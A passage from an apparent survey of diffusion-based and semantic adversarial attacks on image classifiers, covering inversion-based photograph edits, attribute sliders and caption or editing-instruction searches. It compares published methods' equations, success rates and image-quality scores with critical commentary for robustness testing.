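The search over latents lowers accuracy the most. By itself, it left ResNet-50 with 20.8% accuracy, compared with 85.2% for runner-up guidance alone and 67.9% for the embedding search alone. Combining the latent search with either one left about 14%. The embedding search is not always a good use of queries. Dividing 665 queries between the embedding and latent searches left an average accuracy of 15.4% across the eleven classifiers, while using 720 queries for the latent search alone left 12.1%.

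Chen, Cheng and colleagues also adapted Na's label-only attack to diffusion latents. Even with 7,200 queries, it left ResNet-50 at 45.2% accuracy, compared with 10.3% for their own attack with 720 queries. The comparison is uneven because their own attack uses the victim model's probabilities, which carry more information than labels. The label-only attack also stops at the victim's decision boundary, and many of its images went back to the correct class when the team rounded the pixel values to save them as image files.

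### When the guidance is too strong

Every method has a setting that can make the attack succeed more often but the images less realistic. AdvDiff's images become covered with noisy textures when its scale is 10 instead of 0.7. ScoreAG's new CIFAR-10 images stay coherent up to $s_y=0.5$ but are visibly worse at 1.0. Even at $s_y=0.125$, people recognised the intended class in only 70% of the new images that fooled the classifier. In the 2026 attack, strong runner-up guidance raised the FID from 59.6 to 67.4.

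NatADiff's joint prompt can fail without producing a visible defect that would warn the tester. As Collins and colleagues raised $\lambda$ from 0 to 0.5, some pictures came to contain both objects, and in others the target class replaced the original. A classifier that labels a picture of a burger and a banana as "banana" has not clearly made a mistake, and if the picture shows only the banana, the label is correct.

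The automatic scores improved over the same range. Average success rose from 52.1% to 69.5% and the Inception Score from 26.1 to 32.0, while the FID to ordinary ImageNet photographs fell from 67.7 to 61.7. But a picture that has changed from a burger into a well-drawn banana can score well on all these measures, because none of them depends on whether it still shows a burger. Collins and colleagues chose $\lambda=0.2$ after looking at the images themselves.

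Damaged images can also raise the success rate. NatADiff reached its highest average success rate, 73.2%, when ViT-H supplied the gradient and the targets were random, but its Inception Score fell to 15.3. Collins and colleagues attribute part of that success to artefacts. They say the diffusion model could not generate a realistic image that ViT-H would put in an unrelated class, so the guidance forced it to produce a damaged one.

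## Editing a real photograph through diffusion inversion

An attacker can alter a particular photograph by using inversion to find the noise that a diffusion model would turn into it. The attacker then changes this noise to raise a classifier's loss and applies ordinary denoising to produce the altered picture. The survey *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026) lists this method as one of four families of diffusion attacks on image classifiers.

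All the attacks below use Stable Diffusion or part of it, so they first compress the photograph $x$ to a smaller array $z_0=E(x)$. Inversion then adds noise over $\tau$ steps to reach $z_\tau$, and the attack searches for a change $\delta$ to that array. If the change has a limit $\kappa$, the perturbation set is

$$S(x)=\{D(G_\tau(z_\tau+\delta)):\|\delta\|_\infty\le\kappa\},$$

where $G_\tau$ stands for the $\tau$ denoising steps and $D$ is the decoder. The attacker usually has no access to the victim's weights, so the search raises the loss of a surrogate and relies on transfer.

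### Finding the noise

A DDIM step has no randomness, so one can rearrange its formula to get $z_t$ from $z_{t-1}$. But the rearranged formula contains $\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t)$, the noise prediction for the very array one is trying to find. DDIM inversion uses $\epsilon_\theta(z_{t-1},t)$ instead:

$$z_t=\sqrt{\frac{\bar\alpha_t}{\bar\alpha_{t-1}}}\;z_{t-1}+k_t\,\epsilon_\theta(z_{t-1},t),\qquad k_t=\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}-\sqrt{\frac{\bar\alpha_t(1-\bar\alpha_{t-1})}{\bar\alpha_{t-1}}}.$$

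This assumes, as *DIA* (2025) spells out, that the two predictions are nearly equal. The error in $z_t$ is $k_t$ times the difference between them. If $\bar\alpha$ falls from 0.9 to 0.8 in one step, $k_t$ is 0.15. If it falls only to 0.89, $k_t$ is 0.017, and the two predictions are also closer together. Smaller steps therefore make the inversion more accurate but slower.

Text guidance makes the problem worse. As Chen, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Content-based Unrestricted Adversarial Attack*, explain, guidance at Stable Diffusion's default strength of 7.5 amplifies the small error at each step, and the accumulated errors produce visible artefacts. Their method, Adversarial Content Attack (ACA), uses an existing repair. It inverts the photograph at guidance strength 1 and stores every array $z^*_t$ along the way. It then denoises at strength 7.5 and adjusts the embedding of the empty prompt,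 $\varnothing_t$, at each step to minimise

$$\|z^*_{t-1}-z_{t-1}(\bar z_t,t,c,\varnothing_t)\|_2^2,$$

where $\bar z_t$ is the current array and $c$ is the photograph's caption. This keeps the denoising close to the stored path, so it ends near the original photograph.

### The cost of the gradient

To learn how a change in the noise affects the surrogate's loss, an attack has to differentiate through every denoising step:

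$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_\tau}=\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_0}\,\frac{\partial z_0}{\partial z_1}\cdots\frac{\partial z_{\tau-1}}{\partial z_\tau}.$$

Each factor after the first involves a full pass through the denoising network. Standard backpropagation stores the network's intermediate values for all these passes, so memory use grows roughly in proportion to $\tau$.

The two attacks that introduced this approach in 2023 handle its computational demands differently. *Diffusion Models for Imperceptible and Transferable Adversarial Attack* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) presents DiffAttack, which inverts the photograph through only 5 of 20 DDIM steps. That chain is short enough to differentiate in full on one consumer graphics card, and the attack updates the array 30 times.

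ACA inverts all the way to $z_T$ and replaces the long product with a constant, a shortcut called the skip gradient. The DDIM formula for the estimated clean image contains the term $z_T/\sqrt{\bar\alpha_T}$. If one ignores that the noise prediction also depends on $z_T$, the derivative of the estimate is $1/\sqrt{\bar\alpha_T}$. The size of this constant hardly matters, because the update normalises the gradient and then uses only its sign. In effect, ACA moves the starting noise in the direction that would make the finished array more adversarial.

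### Holding the structure in place

DiffAttack minimises a weighted sum of the negative of the surrogate's loss and two terms that use the attention maps inside Stable Diffusion. A cross-attention map records how strongly each part of the image responds to a word in the prompt, and a self-attention map records how strongly the parts respond to one another.

The structure term compares the self-attention maps $S_t$ of the altered image with those of an unaltered copy:

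$$L_{\text{structure}}=\|S_t-S_t^{\text{fixed}}\|_2^2.$$

Self-attention reflects layout more than colour or texture, so the self-attention term discourages moving or reshaping objects. The cross-attention term minimises the variance of the map for the correct class name, which spreads attention evenly over the image. Chen, Chen and colleagues treat the diffusion model as an extra classifier, hoping that an image it no longer associates with the correct class name will also fool other classifiers.

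That term adds little; with Inception-v3 as the surrogate, it lowered the average accuracy of the other networks only from 66.5% to 65.4%. Inversion depth affects image quality more than self-attention control and a better initial reconstruction do. Going back 10 steps gave an FID of 97.9, compared with 66.7 for 5 steps and 57.8 for the original photographs, while the other two changes together lowered the 66.7 only to 62.3. A shallow inversion gives the attack little opportunity to change the layout, because the early denoising steps settle it.

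The main experiment used 1,000 ImageNet photographs and eleven networks, six of which served as surrogates. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, DiffAttack reduced the average accuracy of the other ten networks to 39.2%, and the best pixel attack reduced it to 40.9%. The pixel attack had a much worse FID, 79.8 compared with DiffAttack's 62.6. DiffAttack transferred better by about ten points with two other surrogates, but pixel attacks transferred better with Inception-v3 and ConvNeXt. DiffAttack's advantage is more consistent in image quality than in transfer.

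### When the scene changes

ACA alters noise from which the model must still build the whole layout, and its pictures can differ greatly from the original. *SCA* (Pan, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a woman sitting in a sled disappeared. In another, a cup of coffee remained, but its shape and surroundings changed.

SCA replaces DDIM inversion with one that is exact by construction. It uses the forward process to make a noisy array $z_t$ for every step, each with its own independent noise. These arrays don't lie on any path that the model would naturally follow. SCA therefore solves for the noise $\xi_t$ that would take the model from one to the next:

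$$\xi_t=\frac{z_{t-1}-\hat\mu_t}{\sigma_t}.$$

Here $\hat\mu_t$ is the model's mean for the denoising step. Running the steps with the stored $\xi_t$ reproduces $z_0$ whatever the model predicts, because each $\xi_t$ accounts for the difference between $\hat\mu_t$ and the latent that the step must produce. The attack then changes only $z_T$ and reuses the stored noise. Much of the photograph's content is in that noise, so every step adds some of it back to the image. In the coffee example, SCA changed the pattern in the foam and some text on the cup.

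A detailed caption written by a vision-language model also helps keep the scene the same. With a short caption, the picture drifted from the original, but with no caption, it hardly changed and the attack failed.

SCA can't use the skip gradient effectively, partly because it takes only 10 to 20 large steps. With the skip gradient, its average success rate was 30.7% over five networks, including the surrogate. SCA instead makes small random changes to $z_T$, denoises each version, and estimates the gradient from the differences. This raised the rate to 63.2%. SCA still took about 10 seconds per image, compared with 125 for ACA.

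Pan and colleagues (2024) report an average LPIPS of 0.14 for SCA and 0.60 for ACA, so the new inversion keeps pictures much closer to the originals. They also report slightly better transfer for SCA, but only because its averages include success on the surrogate itself, while ACA's leave it out. With MobileNet-v2 as the surrogate, the reported averages are 58.4% for SCA and 54.4% for ACA. Excluding the surrogate lowers SCA's average to 54.5%, practically the same as ACA's.

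### Teaching the model one photograph

*Enhancing Diffusion-based Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks via Adversary Preferences Alignment* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) argues that fooling a classifier and preserving a picture are conflicting goals. If a single loss combines them, the search can fool the classifier by damaging the picture. The paper's method, APA, handles the two goals in separate stages.

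The first stage fits the diffusion model to the photograph by training LoRA weights, a small set of weights added to the network, using the ordinary diffusion loss on that one image without changing the original weights. The model then tends to reproduce the photograph even from slightly altered noise. The second stage changes $z_T$ to raise the surrogate's loss, with no similarity term. It also steers each late denoising step with the surrogate's gradient, as in guided generation from noise. It averages the loss over intermediate versions of the image so that the attack doesn't overfit to the surrogate.

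Jiang and colleagues tested a one-stage version for comparison. Giving more weight to similarity preserved the picture better but weakened the attack. The two-stage version achieved a better combination of image preservation and attack strength.

The gain in transfer, though, comes from the step-by-step steering and the averaging rather than the separation. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate and the skip gradient, APA without either one reached 48.3% on the other networks, well below ACA's 59.5%. Adding both raised it to 75.3%. The LoRA stage probably improves the picture but reduces transfer somewhat, and the other two parts more than offset that loss.

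A more accurate gradient then raised the rate to 88.0%. This version uses gradient checkpointing, which stores only some intermediate values and recomputes the rest. It also goes back 10 steps instead of 50, so the better gradient may not account for the whole improvement.

*TRAIL* (Xue, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) attacks by changing the denoising network's weights. For each photograph, it updates the weights 100 times to increase the surrogate's error while keeping the image close to the original. It adds random noise for 8 of 80 steps instead of using inversion, and denoises with the altered network under further guidance. To save memory during the weight updates, it denoises to a random step without storing anything, estimates the clean image in a single jump, and differentiates only through that jump.

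Xue and colleagues bound how far the result can move from $z_0$ when the noise level is $\sigma(t^*)$. With probability at least $1-p$, the squared distance is at most

$$\sigma^2(t^*)\Big(C\sigma^2(t^*)+d+2\sqrt{d\log(1/p)}+2\log(1/p)\Big),$$

where $d$ is the number of entries in the array and $C$ limits the size of the network's scaled noise predictions. More noise therefore allows larger changes, which matches the trade-off they measured. But $C$ depends on the weights, and TRAIL changes those. The perturbation set also changes from one photograph to the next, because each photograph gets its own generator.

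With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, TRAIL fooled seven other networks 75.1% of the time on average, compared with 67.3% for DiffAttack and 63.3% for ACA. The same images raised the error rate of CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text, from 30.6% to 70.4%. LLaVA, a chatbot that accepts images, rejected the correct label for 25.1% of them, up from 6.9%. The main comparison includes sample pictures but no distance scores, so it is hard to tell how much of TRAIL's advantage comes from changing the images more.

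### An invertible path

Pan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *IDATA*, remove both the inversion error and most of the memory cost by running two copies of the array together. In each denoising step, the network's prediction for one copy updates the other:

$$u^x=a_tz_t^x+b_t\,\epsilon_\theta(z_t^y,t),\qquad u^y=a_tz_t^y+b_t\,\epsilon_\theta(u^x,t).$$

The constants $a_t$ and $b_t$ come from DDIM. To reverse the step, one computes $\epsilon_\theta(u^x,t)$ and solves the right-hand equation for $z_t^y$, then computes $\epsilon_\theta(z_t^y,t)$ and solves the left-hand equation for $z_t^x$. Unlike in DDIM inversion, no noise prediction has to be approximated. A further reversible step mixes the copies to keep them similar.

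Backpropagation can now recompute each earlier array from the next one instead of storing them all. Peak memory fell from 37.9 to 13.1 gigabytes, with almost no effect on transfer. The attack goes back 20 of 50 steps.

IDATA also uses a wavelet transform to split the array into broad variations and fine detail, and adds $\delta$ only to the broad variations. In Pan and colleagues' (2026) own test, this restriction lowered the average success rate from 67.3% to 65.0%, although they present it as a way to improve transfer. It also reduced LPIPS from 0.159 to 0.138, so its clearer benefit is to how the picture looks.

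### Leaving out the diffusion

*Latent Transfer Attack* uses only the autoencoder, so it doesn't need to compute gradients through the diffusion steps. *Latent Magic* (2023) had already described attacks in the same autoencoder's latent space. The newer attack maximises the surrogate model's average loss over random resizing and cropping, and penalises any pixel that changes by more than 16 out of 255. It also blurs the change to the latent every ten updates.

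The penalty only weakly limits how much the pixel values change. The reported signal-to-noise ratio of 22.3 decibels corresponds to a root-mean-square difference of about 20 steps per pixel value, already above the intended maximum of 16. Part of this difference comes from encoding and decoding the photograph, which gives about 13 steps even without an attack.

The table below compares results with ResNet-50 as the surrogate and 1,000 ImageNet photographs. The success rate is the average share of images that the other networks misclassified, including the roughly 7% to 11% that such networks usually misclassify without an attack. The first two rows come from the IDATA experiments, the next three from Jiang and colleagues, and the last from *Latent Transfer Attack*, with the surrogate excluded from its average.

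| Attack | Other networks | Success rate | LPIPS |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| DiffAttack | 10 | 60.9% | 0.14 |
| IDATA | 10 | 62.7% | 0.13 |
| ACA | 9 | 59.5% | 0.37 |
| APA, changing the noise | 9 | 88.0% | 0.23 |
| APA, changing the prompt embedding | 9 | 62.1% | 0.09 |
| Latent Transfer Attack | 8 | 88.7% | 0.23 |

The IDATA experiments also tested ACA, which scored 60.5% and 0.38, so the top five rows seem roughly comparable. IDATA's lead over DiffAttack is small, and its memory saving is more important. APA's prompt version transfers as well as the 2023 attacks and changes the image less visibly. The two attacks near 88% alter the image more than DiffAttack does.

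The last row suggests that strong transfer doesn't require diffusion. Training the attack to survive many small transformations and choosing smooth changes may be enough. But the same paper's comparison with DiffAttack probably favours its own method too much. It reports a 51.5% success rate for DiffAttack on MobileNet-v2, while Chen, Chen and colleagues' own results correspond to 77.1% with the same surrogate.

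### How semantic the edits are

Some of these attacks clearly edit the content of a photograph. ACA redesigns a cup and its surroundings, and SCA redraws the foam. Someone comparing the pictures could describe what changed, even if the attacker didn't choose the change in advance, as they would with named semantic directions.

Latent Transfer Attack is closer to structured pixel noise passed through a decoder than to a semantic edit. In a Fourier analysis, its changes were much more concentrated in low frequencies than those of pixel attacks, and they tended to follow the shape of the main object. A smooth stain across a dog would have both properties without changing the lighting, pose or breed, so these properties don't show that the changes are semantic.

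People notice these changes easily. In a small study, eight people viewed images one at a time and judged whether each was original or modified. They called 91.5% of the untouched photographs original, but only 19.0% of the Latent Transfer Attack images. The rates were 19.2% and 11.5% for the two pixel attacks and 57.0% for DiffAttack. The question was about visible tampering, so a high rate would not show that an edit is semantic. DiffAttack's rate may be higher only because its changes are faint.

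Smoothness does affect how well the attacks work against defences. When a diffusion model purified the images before classification, Latent Transfer Attack still succeeded 63.9% of the time, compared with 21.9% for the pixel attack that had been strongest against undefended networks. Purification removes fine noise much more easily than a broad shift in colour or shading, so surviving it is weak evidence that an edit has meaning.

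In Jiang and colleagues' tests, the stronger version of APA beat ACA against eleven of twelve defences. The exception was an adversarially trained vision transformer, which ACA fooled 51.1% of the time and APA 42.1%. Training against small pixel changes may give some protection against APA's subtler edits and less against ACA's redrawn scenes, perhaps because those differ more from pixel noise. ACA's larger changes may also have made some pictures genuinely harder to recognise.

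## Perturbing named attributes and captions

Some attacks search over named attributes, such as the amount of smile in a face or the weather in a caption. When one succeeds, the tester also gets a description of the change that caused the error, provided the name is accurate. By contrast, a search through a photograph's diffusion noise may redraw a cup or remove a passenger from a sled, and someone has to look at the result to learn what changed.

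### Sliders on a face

*Semantic Adversarial Attacks* (Joshi, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2019) uses generators that edit faces. One of them, the Fader Network, has an encoder, a decoder and a vector $a$ with one number per attribute. During training, a discriminator predicts the attributes from the encoder's output, and the encoder learns to leave them out. The decoder must then get them from $a$, so changing the number for eyeglasses adds or removes glasses. The attack holds the photograph $x$ fixed and adjusts only $a$ in $G(x,a)$, where $G$ is the face editor. It reduces the victim's score for the correct class minus its highest score for any other class, the same margin that Dunn and colleagues' attack reduces.

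The victim classifier distinguished male from female faces with 99.7% accuracy. The table gives its accuracy on 500 faces after the search and, for comparison, after the attacker tried ten random settings and kept the worst. AttGAN is a second face editor.

| Editor | Attributes searched | Search | Ten random settings |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Fader Network | Eyeglasses | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Fader Network | Age | 35.0% | 96.0% |
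| Fader Network | Nose shape | 14.0% | 90.0% |
| Fader Network | Eyeglasses, chubbiness, pale skin | 3.0% | 89.0% |
| Fader Network | Age, chubbiness, pale skin | 1.0% | 81.0% |
| AttGAN | Five, including moustache and hair colour | 70.4% | 32.8% |
| AttGAN | The same five and eyebrows | 39.4% | 40.4% |

Changing more attributes made the attack stronger with either editor. The attributes' effects on the classifier's score add up, as do those of the numbers in a latent code. Joshi and colleagues prove a related bound on the error rate for two Gaussian clusters of data. This bound depends on the number of attributes, whereas the corresponding bound for pixel attacks depends on the number of pixels.

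In the five-attribute AttGAN experiment, ten random settings caused far more classification errors than the gradient search, so the search missed many errors within its own perturbation set. The 70.4% figure is therefore weak evidence of how robust the classifier is to those five attributes.

Some of the "errors" may also be reasonable answers, because people use moustaches, eyebrows and face shape to tell men from women, and these edits were large. The biggest pixel change in the strongest attack was 1.74, apparently on a scale from −1 to 1, where the largest possible change is 2. The PGD attack used for comparison seems to have been poorly tuned. Joshi and colleagues gave it the same limit and report that it left 26.2% accuracy, which makes their own attack look stronger. Within that limit PGD could replace almost the whole picture, so a well-tuned version should have brought accuracy close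 to zero.

### A named attribute with unnamed weights

Sliders can also fail almost completely. Qiu, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *SemanticAdv*, attacked face verification, where a system decides whether two photographs show the same person. The attacker wants a photograph of person A to match person B. An attribute editor called StarGAN makes a second version of A's photograph with one attribute changed, out of 17 that mostly concern expression and hair colour. The simplest search then varies a single number $\alpha$ between 0 and 1:

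$$x'=G(x,\;\alpha c+(1-\alpha)c_{\text{new}}),$$

where $c$ lists A's real attributes and $c_{\text{new}}$ the changed ones. This succeeded 0.08% of the time against one network, which corresponds to a single face out of the 1,280 tested. Against three others it never exceeded 0.31%.

Qiu and colleagues therefore mixed the two versions inside the generator. They took the feature maps that StarGAN's encoder produces for each version and blended them with a separate weight for every entry:

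$$x'=G_{\text{dec}}\big(\beta\odot G_{\text{enc}}(x,c)+(1-\beta)\odot G_{\text{enc}}(x,c_{\text{new}})\big).$$

The success rate rose to about 100%. The attribute still determines which two images are mixed, but the attack can now take one feature from the blonde version and the neighbouring feature from the dark-haired one. A smoothness penalty discourages abrupt switches between neighbouring positions. Even so, "blonde hair" no longer describes what changed, because the change depends on the particular $\beta$, which has no name.

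These results probably differ from Joshi's because the tasks differ. Changing age or nose shape can easily move a face towards the boundary between male and female, but changing how much a person smiles hardly ever makes them look like another specific person.

SemanticAdv was still useful for finding errors. Images it made to attack one network also fooled Face++, a commercial verification service, in 67.7% of attempts, compared with 56.1% for the best pixel attack. An adversarially trained network kept 46.7% accuracy under PGD but only 10% under SemanticAdv.

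The results by attribute are harder to interpret. At a stricter matching threshold, edits named "mouth slightly open" and "arched eyebrows" succeeded less than half the time, while "pale skin" succeeded much more often. Qiu and colleagues suggest that the verification networks are more robust to local shape than to colour. But a change of skin tone alters the feature map over the whole face, so the attack can change more by adjusting the weights in $\beta$. The ranking may reflect how much the attack can change with each attribute.

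### Directions inside a diffusion model

Diffusion models have no built-in control for age or glasses. *Semantic Adversarial Attacks via Diffusion Models* (Wang, Duan and colleagues, 2023) presents one of the first diffusion attacks described as semantic, and it doesn't use named attributes. The attack adjusts the noise for a photograph, the weights of the diffusion model, or both, until a face-recognition network errs, while an LPIPS term keeps the picture similar to the original. With access to the network's gradients, it succeeded at least 99% of the time, compared with 71.8% for an attribute-based baseline. Wang and colleagues count it as an advantage that the attack needs no attribute annotations, but the search doesn't show which attribute changed.

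*SemDiff* puts names back. Dai, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SemDiff*, work with the deepest feature maps $h_t$ of the denoising network, where earlier research had found directions that correspond to recognisable changes. For each attribute $i$ they train a small network $F_i$ that outputs a direction, and the attack adds a weighted sum of these at each early denoising step:

$$h_t\leftarrow h_t+\sum_i w_{i,t}\,F_i(h_t,t).$$

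To learn "smiling", the training compares the phrases "smiling face" and "face" in CLIP's representation, and rewards $F_i$ when the edited and unedited images differ in the same direction as the phrases. The attack then chooses the weights to minimise

$$L(f(\hat x_0),y_a)+\lambda_1L(g(\hat x_0),y)+\lambda_2\sum_i|w_{i,t}|.$$

Here $\hat x_0$ is the estimated clean image, $y_a$ is the wrong answer the attacker wants, and $g$ is an auxiliary classifier that should still return the correct label $y$. The last term keeps each edit small. Using the noisy image instead of $\hat x_0$ cut the success rate from 100% to 65.7%, which is consistent with Kollovieh and colleagues' argument for giving the victim model a clean estimate.

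The 100% success rate is for attacks that try to make a ResNet-50 classify women's faces as male by adjusting weights on smiling, youth, tan, jawline and eyebrows. To reach it, Dai and colleagues (2025) train each $F_i$ to fool the victim as well as to match its name. With directions trained only to match their names, the success rate was 76.6%, and the average weight was more than twice as large. The "smiling" direction in the stronger attack is therefore partly a smile and partly whatever else lowers the victim's confidence, so its name is less accurate, much as in SemanticAdv.

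When the attacker increased one attribute at a time until the classifier failed, the smile direction succeeded in 90.6% of attempts, eyebrows in 69.3% and jawline in 45.6%. These results are easier to interpret than the joint search's 76.6%. The joint search could have matched the 90.6% by using the smile direction alone, so its lower rate must come from the penalty on weights or from an incomplete search.

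For animals, the attributes included "fur of cat", "short snout of cat" and "pointed ears of cat". The attack applied these to images of dogs to make the classifier label them "cat". If an image has enough of all three attributes, it is hard to say that this label is wrong.

### From sliders to sentences

Each new slider requires annotated data or a newly trained direction. A text-to-image model accepts almost any description, so we can instead define perturbations by changing the words of a caption.

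Having a text prompt does not mean that an attack searches over text. Kuurila-Zhang, Chen and Zhao (2025), in *VENOM*, let the user describe the scene in words, but the adversarial change comes from the victim's gradient during denoising, as in AdvDiff. They smooth the gradient $g_t$ over successive steps,

$$v_t=\beta v_{t+1}+(1-\beta)g_t,$$

and add a multiple of $v_t$ to the latent array. They also switch the guidance off as soon as the unfinished image fools the victim, and on again if later denoising undoes the effect. The switch brought the FID down from 36.1 to 15.1, and the smoothing improved it only slightly further.

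VENOM fooled the ResNet-50 that supplied the gradients 99.2% of the time, but a vision transformer only 35.0% of the time. Even that 35.0% may be largely ordinary mistakes, because ResNet-50 recognised only 72% of the images generated without an attack, after Kuurila-Zhang and colleagues had removed the class names that Stable Diffusion tends to misread. They argue that rival attacks transfer better mainly because those attacks ruin many of the images, and they judge nearly half the images from two of them invalid.

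*LANCE* (Prabhu, Yenamandra and colleagues, 2023) does change the text. One model writes a caption for a real photograph, and a language model changes one aspect of the caption: the subject, another object, the background, an adjective, or the type of picture, such as photo or painting. A filter rejects changes that are too close in meaning to the class name. Stable Diffusion then edits the photograph to match the new caption, using the same corrected inversion as ACA. The method reuses attention maps from the original image to keep the rest of the scene in place.

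LANCE chooses edits without using the classifier, so it measures sensitivity to typical edits rather than worst-case ones. On 15 ImageNet classes that classifiers often recognise by context, its edits lowered accuracy by 4 to 8 points, with ResNet-50 falling from 79.9% to 74.0%. Reconstructing the photographs without any edit changed accuracy by at most 0.4 points, so damage from the inversion was not the main cause. Replacing random words affected all four classifiers less than LANCE's edits did.

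Captions make a classifier's failures easier to diagnose. Prabhu and colleagues grouped similar edits within a class and looked for the groups that changed the classifier's confidence most. ResNet-50's confidence in "dog sled" depended heavily on the breed, and replacing huskies with schnauzers could make it fail. Its confidence in "howler monkey" depended on the background colour. A developer can act on such findings, for instance by collecting photographs of sleds with other breeds, but can't get comparable guidance from a latent code that fools the network.

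### Stacking edits in the Goldilocks Zone

A 4-to-8-point drop leaves open how bad things get if one searches for harmful captions. Sivakumar, Ferraro and Gokhale (2026), in *Stress-Testing Visual Recognition and Reasoning in the Goldilocks Zone*, add that search. The name refers to images that differ more from ordinary test photographs than pixel attacks do, but less than sketches or cartoons. For a photograph of a dragonfly, the procedure runs as follows:

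1. It starts from the caption "a photo of a dragonfly". A language model writes ten variants, each with one addition: something else in the scene, a new property of the dragonfly, or a new setting. Every variant must keep the word "dragonfly".
2. A second language model computes the perplexity of each variant, and the procedure discards those at 80 or above.
3. SDXL, a version of Stable Diffusion, draws one image for each remaining caption.
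4. An object detector looks for a dragonfly, and the procedure discards images where it finds none.
5. A surrogate classifier, ResNet-50 in the main experiments, computes its loss on each remaining image. The caption behind the highest loss becomes the starting caption for the next round, and later edits may not remove what it added.

Perplexity measures how unexpected a text is to a language model. For a caption of $n$ tokens (words or parts of words) $w_1,\dots,w_n$, it is

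$$\exp\!\Big(-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\log p(w_i\mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})\Big).$$

A perplexity of 80 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain about each token as if it were choosing among 80 equally likely ones. The filter catches garbled captions but can miss fluent ones that describe implausible scenes. After three rounds, one caption placed a dragonfly on a porcelain teacup against a blurred pond, "surrounded by tiny orbiting planets". Scoring with two other language models gave nearly identical results, so the choice of scorer hardly matters, though this could be because the filter rarely removes anything important.

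Sivakumar and colleagues report that classification accuracy fell by about 45 points on average across datasets of objects, food, cars, scenes and textures. Most of the loss comes from stacking perturbations over several rounds. In one test with four ImageNet classifiers, mean accuracy was 77.0% after one round, 49.5% after two and 24.0% after three. Accuracy was even lower in every round on images from two other generators. On the same classes, accuracy was 22.6% on the third-round images and 27.1% on the real photographs of ImageNet-A.

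They ran LANCE on the same source images and, to make the comparison fairer, also used the surrogate to select LANCE's hardest edit. The Goldilocks images were harder than LANCE's on most datasets after one round and much harder after three. Three rounds took 1.68 minutes of GPU time per image, compared with 19.35 minutes for LANCE's single edit. However, LANCE edits a particular photograph and tries to preserve the rest of it, which requires a slow inversion. The classification version of the Goldilocks procedure takes only the label from the photograph and generates everything else from scratch, so there is no original to compare against to isolate the effect of one edit.

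When Sivakumar and colleagues generated images of ImageNet classes from the unedited template, the classifiers' accuracy fell by no more than 1 point and sometimes rose. This is good evidence against a general problem with SDXL's style. It is weaker evidence about crowded scenes, where the generator may draw the dragonfly small, half hidden or badly. Three rounds of randomly chosen edits would be a useful further control, since they would produce equally crowded images without selecting for errors.

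Adding objects creates a more serious problem, because the added object can also be a correct label. These edits lowered accuracy far more than changes to the original object's appearance or setting. "Hot-air balloon" was the most common of the edits that all six surrogates tended to select, with 569 images across the dataset, and "balloon" is an ImageNet class. If a classifier must give one label to an image of a dragonfly beside a large balloon, "balloon" correctly names something in the image. The detector checks whether the dragonfly is present, but not whether it is the obvious object to label, and people who checked about 700 images found that the detector also makes mistakes about presence.

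Sivakumar and colleagues tested a standard ResNet-50, one adversarially trained against pixel changes, and two trained to withstand broader shifts in the data. None of the robust versions did significantly better than the standard one. Robustness to noise may not carry over to changes of scene. But the test itself probably causes some of the shared failure, because such training wouldn't teach a network which of two visible objects the tester has in mind.

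Visual question answering avoids much of this ambiguity, because the question specifies what to look for. A model asked which animal is in the picture should still answer "cow" when the cow wears a crown. For this task, the team began with human-written captions and kept only questions whose answer was a physical object that the detector could confirm. They excluded questions about colours, rooms, times and counts, which the edits might change. Average accuracy across eight vision-language models, which take both images and text, fell by about 23 points. The drop is half as large as in classification, but more of it probably comes from real mistakes.

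### Searching over instructions to an image editor

The Goldilocks search uses a surrogate and generates each image from scratch. In *Discovering Natural Transformation Vulnerabilities in Black-Box Vision Models*, Song, Go and Jung (2026) instead edit an existing photograph and query the victim model directly, without access to its weights. Their method searches over written instructions to an image editor, such as a request for heavy fog. In each round, a language model that is given the photograph proposes one change of background, one of weather and one of material or colour. The editor carries out each instruction, and the attack scores the result by subtracting the victim's confidence in the correct class from its highest confidence in any other class. A positive score means that the victim misclassifies the image. The language model then receives the best and worst instructions and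 proposes more specific versions of the best. A second routine combines instructions, for example a new background and fog, and keeps a combination only if it raises the score. When an image fools the victim, the language model also checks that the main object is preserved and that the edit looks plausible. Because the same model proposes and approves the changes, this check is not fully independent.

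The attack was allowed at most 100 queries per photograph. It succeeded against eight ImageNet classifiers between 77.9% and 97.7% of the time, and successful attacks needed 6 to 14 queries on average. The two adversarially trained networks were the easiest to fool. Earlier query-based attacks did much worse on most of the networks, but many of them allow only small changes to the pixels, so they had far fewer possible images to choose from.

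Song and colleagues (2026) address the balloon problem by counting an attack as a failure if the instruction mentions another ImageNet class and the victim model outputs that class. Such mentions occurred in 0.9% to 6.5% of instructions.

They also tested whether an instruction that works on one photograph works on others. They applied each instruction unchanged to 50 new photographs of the same class, 21,500 in all, and ran eleven classifiers on the results. The average error rate was 42% to 44%, depending on the network used to find the instructions, compared with 27% to 31% for instructions found without the guided search. The difference of 12 to 15 points measures the search's contribution better than the totals do, because the totals include photographs that the classifiers would have got wrong anyway. This difference still suggests that some weaknesses belong to a whole class, not just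 to one picture.

### What the names leave out

Searching over named attributes makes errors easier to explain but finds fewer of them. The clearest example is SemanticAdv, where searching over the amount of one named attribute almost never succeeded, while searching over the unnamed mixture almost always did. A tester who searched only the named attributes could easily conclude that a very fragile network was robust.

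Text allows far more changes than a handful of sliders, but a search tries few of them. The Goldilocks procedure considers at most ten captions a round, or thirty in three rounds, and the black-box attack stops at 100 queries. Prabhu and colleagues point out that some changes are hard to put into words. A slight shift in viewpoint or an odd shadow across a face may never appear in a caption, though a search over latent codes could find it. A caption search is therefore better at finding and describing weaknesses than at showing that none exist.

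The descriptions themselves can be wrong, because generators often change several things at once. This is called entanglement. Let $u_j$ be the visible properties of an image and $a$ the amount of a named attribute. The effect of $a$ on the classifier's score $s$ is

$$\frac{ds}{da}=\sum_j\frac{\partial s}{\partial u_j}\,\frac{du_j}{da}.$$

Suppose that raising the smile slider by 1 also makes a face look 0.3 units younger, and that the classifier ignores smiles but adds 2 points to its score per unit of apparent age. The score then falls by 0.6, and the classifier appears to the tester to react to smiling, although it reacts only to age.

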